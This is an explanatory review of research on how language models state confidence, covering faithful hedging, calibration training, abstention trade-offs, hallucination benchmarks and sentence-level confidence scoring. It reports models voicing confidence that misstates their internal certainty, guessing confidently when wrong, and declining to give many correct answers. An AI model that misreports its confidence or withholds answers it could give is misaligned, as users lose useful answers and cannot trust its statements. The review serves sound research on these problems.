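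The survey also included the open model Tülu 3 8B at three stages of post-training. With the best prompts, its faithfulness score changed little between stages, from 0.52 after instruction tuning to 0.53 after preference tuning and 0.55 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All the models in the survey are now old.

### Do models use hedges consistently in their own way?

These scores are based on what hedges mean to people. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but always at the same level of confidence, in which case a developer could translate its hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contained a particular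 hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

Hedges had fairly stable meanings within a task. When the researchers used the average confidence associated with a hedge to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In several models, the same hedge tended to go with more stable answers on datasets where the model was more accurate. A user who learned what "probably" meant in such a model's easy answers would therefore trust the word too much in its hard ones.

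Different hedges also went with similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan measured the spread by taking the average confidence for each hedge, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. The results ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's hedges had a mean confidence of 0.8, a result of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only about 6 percentage points. Those two Gemini models also had the smallest prediction errors, but this may be weak evidence that they hedge well, because confidence is easy to predict from a hedge when every hedge goes with nearly the same confidence.

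Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. In such models, the presence of a hedge seems more informative than the choice of hedge. Firm wording was also less trustworthy than doubtful wording, which more often reflected real instability. The least faithful replies mostly used wordings that usually went with high confidence, which suggests that models sometimes use these out of habit.

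### Prompting a model to hedge

The easiest remedy is to give the model better instructions. MetaFaith, a method from Liu, Yona and colleagues' paper of the same name, uses one language model to write instructions for another. The most effective instructions told the second model that it was highly aware of its own confidence and gave examples of hedging language. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and creative works, many of them obscure.

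| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges | Examples plus self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

In all four models, at least half of the gain came from the examples. Telling a model that it is self-aware adds a few points, but this doesn't show that the model has any special access to its own confidence. People who compared the replies preferred those produced with MetaFaith 83% of the time.

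Part of the gain may come just from hedging more. GPT-4o mini scored 0.75, which it would also get by sounding half sure of everything. Liu and Cohan also tried an instruction of this kind on four models, and in all four the hedges clustered more tightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The instruction can make a model's wording more cautious on average but its choice of hedge less informative.

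### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema and colleagues propose Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which teaches a model to hedge by training it on its own answers. The researchers had a model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times and measured its confidence in each answer by how often the other answers contradicted it. They matched each confidence level to a hedge, from "impossible" for 0–10% through "possible" for 40–55% to "certain" for 90–100%. Another model then worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the results. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, and training took about two and a half hours on a single processor once the examples were ready.

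On new PopQA questions, cMFG rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B, from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B, and from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B. The 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence at the end, such as "It is likely", produced lower scores, between 0.59 and 0.73.

Some of the trained model's sentences would confuse a reader. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it sometimes named a person and said it was "almost impossible" that they directed it. That wording fits an answer the model rarely gives when asked again, but it sounds like a denial. About a third of the 13B model's PopQA answers used "impossible", the hedge for the lowest confidence. "I don't know" would usually be clearer.

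FUT did worse when Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tested it on other models and a wider range of tasks. Its cMFG* score was 0.66 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 on Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. How well FUT works may depend heavily on the model and on how closely the new questions resemble the training data.

### Rewarding faithful confidence

In June 2026, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues published their own method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). "Metacognitive" refers to a model's judgments of its own performance. RLMF trains a model to give a number between 0 and 1 after each sentence, and a separate model later turns the numbers into words.

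The main reward compares the stated number $s_i$ for each sentence with the intrinsic confidence $C_i$:

$$r_{\text{faith}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(s_i-C_i)^2\right]$$

If the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.6, it gets a faithfulness reward of 1 for stating 0.6 and about 0.88 for stating 0.95. It also gets smaller rewards for answering correctly, for stating confidence that matches whether the answer is correct, and for following the format. The faithfulness reward has 12 times the weight of each of the two rewards that depend on the correct answer.

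Up to this point, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning with a new target. The metacognitive part comes after each reply, when the model rates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its true confidence. The researchers compare this rating, $p$, with the share of sentences $g$ whose stated number was within 0.10 of the measured intrinsic confidence:

$$Z=1-(p-g)^2$$

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares 32 replies to each question. If a reply's faithfulness is above the group's average, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1+Z$. Suppose a reply has two sentences, and only one has an accurate number, so $g=0.5$. If the model rates itself 0.5, $Z$ is 1 and that part of the signal doubles. If it rates itself 1, $Z$ is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for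 being unfaithful and correctly predicting it.

This is meant to favor replies that the model judges accurately, on the theory that a model that can assess its own performance can better improve it. However, the multipliers for good and bad self-ratings are often close, as in this example. The researchers didn't test a fixed multiplier with no self-rating, so some of the benefit may come simply from giving more weight to the most faithful replies.

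### Turning the numbers into words

After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the replies. It receives the original answer, 20 hedges that suit each sentence's confidence number, and a description of the style and audience. The researchers matched hedges to numbers using surveys of how people interpret the hedges. Gemini must add the hedges without changing any facts.

With a separate step, developers can change the style without retraining the model. It also avoids a weakness of reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and faithfulness scores don't penalize that repetition. But an assistant would need to run the second step before showing each answer. The rewriter doesn't have to be a large model, though, since Qwen3-8B did about as well.

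Three graduate students compared the rewritten replies with FUT's on 120 examples. They preferred the rewritten ones 98% of the time for both variety and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to context. This is good evidence that RLMF's hedges read better than FUT's rather mechanical ones. The comparison didn't measure whether readers make better decisions with them.

### How much training improves faithfulness

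The table gives average cMFG* and accuracy over the ten datasets in the MetaFaith survey. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" uses the same rewards and training questions as RLMF but leaves out the self-ratings.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, cMFG* | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
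| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

When prompted to hedge faithfully, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. The small trained models were more faithful than all three but much less accurate; Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% of the questions right. A model that always sounded half sure would also have done better than the three large models on this measure. None of the three is its developer's latest, so the scores may not represent the best current assistants.

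The gain over the original Llama model is uncertain. The original model's scores on all ten datasets are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older cMFG, so 0.60 may not be comparable with the other figures. The self-ratings also helped less on most models than the headline figure of "up to 63%", which comes from Qwen3-8B. On the other three models tested, RLMF scored only 0.07 higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers report that ordinary training often produced garbled text, which may explain its poor score on Qwen3-8B.

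The trained models scored 0.82 to 0.84, above the 0.75 that a model could get by always hedging the same way, and more detailed results suggest that they learned to vary their hedging with their confidence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama's faithfulness on PopQA was 0.71 for answers with an intrinsic confidence of 0.1 or less, and 0.90 for those above 0.9. A model that always stated 50% would get about 0.55 in both groups. On the MMLU exam, the figures were 0.59 and 0.98. There, the model had learned to be firm about its stable answers but was still far too confident about its least stable ones.

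The reinforcement learning used only 2,000 PopQA questions, yet both models scored at least 0.81 on every dataset, including competition mathematics. Training on questions about answerability, hallucinations or math problems instead gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. This is a weaker test of transfer than it seems, because the researchers had already fine-tuned each model on replies to 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, labeled with the measured intrinsic confidence. Without that stage, Llama still averaged about 0.8, but Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.69. Some of the drop may come from formatting, because the fine-tuning also taught the models how to present their numbers.

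These tests also turned off extended reasoning, or minimized it where they couldn't turn it off. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies seven models reasoning at length on five datasets that include mathematics, science and law. It finds that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, changes a model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive it sounds. A developer who distilled a model that hedged faithfully would therefore need to check whether its wording still matched its internal confidence.

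### When faithfulness and accuracy conflict

Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.6 in each of a group of answers, but only 30% of them are right. A faithful model would call each answer "likely", while a calibrated one would call it "doubtful". RLMF rewards both kinds of agreement, but with weights of 12 and 1. For a one-sentence answer, the stated number that earns the most is

$$s=\frac{12\times0.6+1\times0.3}{13}\approx0.58$$

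The model would therefore learn to use "likely", even though most of these answers are wrong. Developers could choose different weights, but no single number can match both 60% and 30%.

Eikema and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that hedges should communicate what a model believes, and that other training should make those beliefs accurate.

Improving one kind of agreement can also worsen the other. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLMF raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, but the Brier score for its intrinsic confidence worsened from 0.20 to 0.26 (lower is better), although accuracy was almost the same. Llama's wording matched its consistency more closely, but that consistency had become a less reliable sign that its answers were correct. For Qwen3-8B, both measures improved.

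Liu, Yona and colleagues also found a conflict in the other direction, in which methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can make a model's wording less faithful to its own uncertainty. SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words in an answer, lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13. Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts a model to list facts and reflect on them before answering, lowered it to 0.21. The size of these drops is doubtful, because even the least faithful wording should score at least 0.2 when single-claim answers fill all ten confidence ranges. Adjusting the temperature, which can repair the calibration of token probabilities, lowered GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA to 0.53 but raised its score on MMLU from 0.53 to 0.59.

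## Does calibration training catch errors on unfamiliar questions?

Calibration training catches some errors on unfamiliar questions, mostly those where the model gives different answers when asked repeatedly. When a model gives the same wrong answer each time, training on other topics does little to lower its confidence. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind mainly because they have learned more facts. The most accurate model on one current test of factual knowledge still gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

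### Ten models that predicted their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions. Each model predicted before answering and without reasoning at length, so the prediction had to depend on the model's knowledge rather than its ability to check a finished answer.

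The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The researchers kept whole topics out of training. For example, models trained on surgery, pharmacology and 16 other medical categories were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the test topic was easy multiplication, which was much closer to the training topics than in medicine because the models had trained on harder multiplication and easy addition.

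For each question, the researchers took two measurements from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency is how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, whichever it is:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$, and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. A model that gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88, whether or not that option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if the option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

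The researchers then added a linear probe and a small set of extra parameters to each model, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73, with increases for every model and dataset. However, the 0.04 is for percentages the models wrote, while the 0.73 is for the probe's output. The researchers also gave the chat models plain text without the usual chat formatting, which may have made their written percentages worse than a user would see. Correlation also does not measure calibration, since a model that always stated half its true accuracy would be miscalibrated but have a correlation of 1.

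After this training, the models could no longer answer questions, so a developer using the method would have to run the trained copy alongside the original assistant.

### What the trained confidence followed

After calibration training, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on the medical test topics. Its confidence was about right on questions it knew well but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On easy multiplication, however, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

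The table gives confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models. A negative number means that confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Academic or medical questions | New topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Arithmetic | Easy multiplication | +0.27 |
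| Arithmetic | Academic and medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All the datasets | −0.13 |

Arithmetic doesn't explain the exception, because the confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on arithmetic too. Yax and colleagues think the important factor is how close a question is to the training data. They used another model to measure how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

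The models learned to follow consistency early in training. Later they also learned almost perfectly how accurate they were on each academic and medical training question, but this didn't carry over to new topics. More training on the same questions is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer probabilities, so consistency may just have been the easiest thing to read there. The researchers repeated the training with the probe in the middle. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and accuracy's advantage over consistency on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. On the other datasets, confidence still followed consistency.

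### Why a firm mistake looks like knowledge

Training can teach a model to lower its confidence in wrong answers only if it can detect some difference between them and its right ones. It may be able to do so on a familiar topic. For example, a model that has often failed at questions about tax law can learn to be less confident about them. On an unfamiliar topic, it has no record of past errors to learn from and has to rely on how certain it is of each answer. It may be equally certain of a falsehood and a fact if its training text repeated them equally often.

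Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a new topic with complete consistency and gets 85 right. If consistency is all it has to go on, the best it can do is state 85% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated on these questions but would not catch any of the 15 errors.

This account fits results from other training methods. Models trained with RLCR, which rewards percentages that match correctness, had calibration errors above 0.2 on datasets outside their training. Models trained with RLMF, which rewards percentages that match consistency, stayed fairly well calibrated across ten datasets. Xi and colleagues also found that a model's calibration transferred less well when they trained it directly on its success rates than when they trained it on a probe's estimates.

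The evidence from Yax and colleagues is limited to small models, which the researchers compressed further to fit on one processor. They trained each model on one dataset at a time, while a developer could train on thousands of topics and leave far fewer questions unfamiliar. The study also excluded reasoning, which may reveal that a model's first answer contradicts other information it has. A prediction made in advance can't take that contradiction into account.

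### What it costs to decline the doubtful answers

Yona and colleagues argue that developers have reduced factual errors mostly by giving models more knowledge, not by making them better at recognizing what they don't know. They conjecture that this recognition is inherently difficult, because a model's confidence may never cleanly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, however well calibrated it is.

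Their evidence is that published AUROC values range from 0.70 to 0.85. The published results include an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies. These models are old, but newer training methods have not clearly done better. RLCR reached 0.69 on HotpotQA, and Xi and colleagues reached 0.78 on factual questions outside their training set.

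Yona and colleagues' simulation of a model that declines when unsure, with an AUROC of 0.71, shows what such values cost. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions and then corrected the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. Any remaining cost had to come from the overlap. If the model withholds every answer whose original score is below a cutoff $\tau$, then

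$$\text{right answers withheld}=\tau^{1.8},\qquad \text{wrong answers given}=(1-\tau)^{1.3}$$

The first is a share of all right answers, and the second is a share of all wrong ones. Since 25% of the answers are wrong, reducing errors to 5% of questions requires $0.25(1-\tau)^{1.3}=0.05$, which gives a cutoff of about 0.71. By the formula, the model then withholds 54% of its right answers, close to the 52% that the researchers found in their random sample.

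The 5% in this calculation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. With the same two distributions, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers to get that share down to 5%. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near the top of the scale, where real models may differ, but it suggests that abstention can withhold even more than 52% of right answers.

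Two other findings support the conjecture. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess misbehavior. The models learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations, as one would expect if they couldn't detect the hallucinations. Several studies have found that longer reasoning makes models hallucinate more and decline to answer less often.

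Yona and colleagues also cite proofs that no computable model can learn every truth. These are weaker support because a proof about every conceivable question provides little evidence about how well a model could recognize its errors on the questions people actually ask.

### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that the model give its doubtful answers rather than withhold them, with hedges that match its confidence. Suppose a model has 60% intrinsic confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it declines to give any of them, users lose 60 right answers. If it states them all flatly, users get 40 confident errors. If it says that each is likely but uncertain, users get the 60 right answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. They compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for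 knowing everything.

They consider this goal feasible because a model's wording only has to match how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is true, and developers can measure both the wording and the consistency. The results from Yax and colleagues are encouraging because consistency was the signal that carried over to new topics. RLMF's results also show that training can bring a model's wording much closer to its consistency.

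But the example works only if the model's consistency roughly matches its accuracy. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that answer would still come without a warning. Yona and colleagues leave such errors to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

Searching for evidence is one way to supply that knowledge. Yona and colleagues expect awareness of uncertainty to become more important as assistants gain search tools, because an assistant needs it to decide when to search and whether to trust the result. However, an assistant that searches only when unsure won't look up a falsehood it is certain of. For questions with serious consequences, it would be safer to search regardless of confidence.

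They also list unsolved problems with their proposal. Training changes what a model knows, so examples of hedged answers go out of date and can teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it can now answer. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, instead of detecting its own uncertainty. The accuracy signal that Yax and colleagues found near the training data could be partly such a shortcut.

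Yona and colleagues disagree with critics who fear that hedging will divert effort from making models more accurate. They argue that the two goals complement each other and that developers already have strong incentives to make models more knowledgeable. They also respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, saying that their proposal concerns facts and not creative work, and that an assistant can flag a single date or line of code without hedging a whole reply.

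### Could a better probe find the truth?

The most serious objection is that models represent whether a statement is true, but researchers haven't found a good enough way to read it. Yona and colleagues discuss this view themselves. The evidence for it includes work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on how models represent true and false statements, and studies by Zorik Gekhman, Hadas Orgad and their colleagues suggesting that models hold knowledge their answers don't show. If this view is right, better probes could improve discrimination, and much of the downside of declining to answer would disappear.

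Yona and colleagues reply that this requires a single representation of truth that works for all kinds of obscure facts, and that truthfulness probes have so far transferred poorly to new kinds of question. They also cite the Marks and Orgad studies, so the two sides agree on much of the evidence and differ mainly on whether better methods will overcome the problem. They add that confidence signals, unlike a universal truth signal, are already available and that researchers have begun to use them in training.

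Xi and colleagues' probe gives each side some support. On a factual dataset it had not trained on, it was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so the model clearly held information that was not reflected in its percentages. But the probe was much weaker at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, so it seems to have mostly detected which questions were hard.

Yax and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against an easily accessible truth signal, because they trained the model as well as the probe, and the confidence estimates still tracked consistency on unfamiliar topics. The experiment can't rule out a signal that appears only in larger models, or one that a model could learn to use by training on many more subjects. A direct test would be to train a large model on a wide range of topics, then check its confidence in wrong answers it gives consistently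 in a subject it had never trained on.

### What the newest models do when they don't know

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions, selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected. Yona and colleagues plotted leading models' results on it and found that most models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models with fewer errors also gave fewer right answers, and none came close to combining high accuracy with few errors. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on these questions rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a large gain in knowledge, but accuracy doesn't measure whether a model got better at recognizing its limits.

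AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures the two separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining has no penalty.

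Results have improved greatly since the test came out in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models then had a positive net score, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. At the time, Artificial Analysis (2025) called a 51% hallucination rate one of the lowest. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67, and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress. Memorized questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because models' scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

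Fable 5.2 leads because it also has the highest accuracy, at 79%. If its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description implies, it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, and roughly one in eight of its full answers would be wrong.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so we also need to know how many right answers the Gemini models give. Neither has one of the top three net scores, which limits their accuracy to about 66%. A model like the one in Yona and colleagues' simulation could reach a 4% rate only by declining so often that its accuracy fell from 75% to about 24%. If the Gemini models' accuracy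 is close to 66%, they are far better than the simulated model at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the conjecture is too pessimistic. If it is closer to 24%, they are mostly giving up correct answers to avoid errors, as Yona and colleagues describe.

Some models now rarely guess when they lack the answer, but the model with the most correct answers still guesses often.

Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the company's overall index of model ability. A model that gets 70% right and declines the rest would earn 12 of these 15 points. If it also guessed on a third of the questions it had declined and got half of those guesses right, it would earn 11.5.

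The test does not measure stated confidence, though. It sorts responses into right, partly right, wrong and declined, with no category for a wrong answer that the assistant said it was unsure of. An assistant that followed Yona and colleagues' advice and offered its doubtful answers as possibilities could therefore have a higher hallucination rate than one that declined to answer.

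## Can confidence be stated for long and open-ended answers?

An assistant can state confidence in a long factual answer if it does so claim by claim or sentence by sentence. Researchers have trained small models to do this, and one model's scores were close to the actual accuracy of its sentences on three sets of factual topics. Claim-level scores are usually weaker at identifying which claims are false, and researchers usually use an automatic fact-checker to measure or train them, which also makes mistakes. Advice, contested questions and creative work often have no right answer for a percentage to refer to, so the assistant has to express doubt another way.

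### What "80% sure" means in a long answer

Suppose an assistant writes a short biography with six independent claims, whose chances of being right are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 80%:

$$\frac{0.95+0.95+0.9+0.9+0.6+0.5}{6}=0.80$$

But the chance that all six are right is only about 22%:

$$0.95\times0.95\times0.9\times0.9\times0.6\times0.5\approx0.22$$

If an assistant adds "I am 80% sure" to each biography it writes, its calibration depends on what the 80% refers to. If 80% of the claims are right but only 22% of the biographies are free of errors, the assistant is perfectly calibrated about individual claims but 58 points overconfident about whole biographies. The gap grows with length. An answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of being free of errors.

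Claims in real answers are seldom independent. If the assistant has confused two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong at once. Without knowing how the six claims depend on each other, we can say only that the chance of a flawless biography is somewhere between 0 and 50%. Working it out requires the chance that each claim is right given that the earlier ones are. For two claims, the rule is

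$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\text{ given }A)$$

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this rule in a set of tests for whether a model's confidence levels are consistent with each other.

Readers also need a separate confidence for each claim, because a single number for the whole text doesn't show them which claims to check. The biography has 1.2 errors on average, and the last two claims account for 0.9 of them. A reader who checked and corrected only those two would be left with 0.3 errors on average and a 73% chance that the text has none.

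### Scoring each claim separately

One way to get claim-level confidence is to add it after the assistant has answered. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a method that works even on models that outsiders can reach only through their text. GPT-4o mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. A model then rates each claim, and the researchers can also generate more answers and count how many contain it. The confidence in a claim is a weighted average of the two:

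$$\text{confidence}=\alpha\times\text{share of answers with the claim}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{rating}$$

With equal weights, a claim that appears in 7 of 10 answers and has a 0.9 rating gets a confidence of 0.8. A final step adjusts the scores to fit a set of claims that the researchers already know to be true or false.

The results are mixed. On TriviaQA, the method had an ECE of 0.006 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.096 for temperature-adjusted probabilities. But its discrimination (AUROC) was lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.765, and its Brier score was worse. With Llama 3.1 8B, its ECE was 0.200, compared with 0.046 for the model's unadjusted probabilities. The researchers say the method helps most with long answers that mix right and wrong claims, but they tested it only on two sets of questions that mostly have short answers.

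Splitting an answer into claims and rating each one worked badly on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.412, because the model stated false claims fluently and rated them highly. Calibration training has the same weakness with consistent mistakes. Having one model cross-examine another's claims reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 0.112, but Mistral 7B's ECE with the same technique was 0.997, so it is not a dependable remedy.

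Splitting an answer into claims also discards the connections between them, which readers may doubt too. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything uncertain in long answers from a small model. The participants marked single words, sentences and whole passages, but also relations between statements. One reader asked why something people had observed in 1054 was "first detected" in 1968, a question that separate confidence scores for the two dates wouldn't resolve.

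### A number after every sentence

Scoring whole sentences avoids the extra step of extracting claims. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, as part of the answer itself. They trained the models on WildHallu, a collection of 7,919 people, places and other topics that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with search results and gave it a factuality score $f$ between 0 and 1. With the model's score $c$ on the same scale, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

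$$f\ln c+(1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

The reward is highest when $c$ matches the sentence's expected factuality. If a sentence is false, the reward is −0.69 for stating 50% confidence and −2.30 for stating 90%, so confident errors are penalized more heavily. Because a sentence can be partly true, a score of 7 means an expected accuracy of about 70%, which is not quite the same as a 70% chance that everything in the sentence is true. The ambiguity of "80% sure" therefore remains, but it applies to a single sentence instead of a whole answer.

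As with short answers, rewarding calibration alone doesn't favor true sentences over false ones. The researchers added smaller rewards for informativeness and format, and report that training preserved the answers' length and accuracy.

The table compares two versions of LoVeC on Llama 3 8B, one trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) and one by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse scores (DPO). All the methods score sentences that the original model wrote. Error is a version of ECE that allows for partly true sentences, and rank correlation measures how well the scores rank sentences by accuracy. LUQ, an earlier method, generates several long answers and measures how much they agree. Bios covers 183 people, and PopQA covers people, cities, films and companies.

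| Method | WildHallu, error | WildHallu, correlation | Bios, error | Bios, correlation | PopQA, error | PopQA, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked directly | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, preference tuning | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 0.63 |

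The original model's scores were almost useless for ranking sentences by accuracy, even on WildHallu, where its average confidence happened to be about right. LoVeC was far better calibrated than LUQ but ranked sentences only slightly better. Rescaling LUQ's scores to match accuracy might remove some of LoVeC's calibration advantage. LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed. It needs only one answer, and it processed 792 test topics about 20 times faster than LUQ. When the models wrote their own answers and scored them at the same time, the error was between 0.04 and 0.11.

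### Training confidence and accuracy in separate stages

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a request, list the claims it might make, and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, CURE, then removes claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and writes the final answer from the rest, with a confidence after each claim.

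Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from corrected examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards relevant, checkable claims.
2. It learns calibration from pairs of replies with the same claims but different confidence levels. In the better reply, a larger model has raised the confidence of true claims and lowered that of false ones.
3. It learns accuracy through further reinforcement learning, which skips the words and numbers that express confidence so as not to disturb them.

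In the third stage, each true claim adds 0.4 points to the reward and each false one subtracts 0.6. A claim with a chance $q$ of being right therefore adds $q-0.6$ on average, so including it raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. In the six-claim biography, leaving out the 50% claim would raise the model's expected reward, and leaving out the 60% claim would not change it.

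The table compares CURE's accuracy with that of L2RF, an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance. It compares CURE's AUROC with that of the original model's token probabilities.

| Test | Accuracy, L2RF | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
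| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

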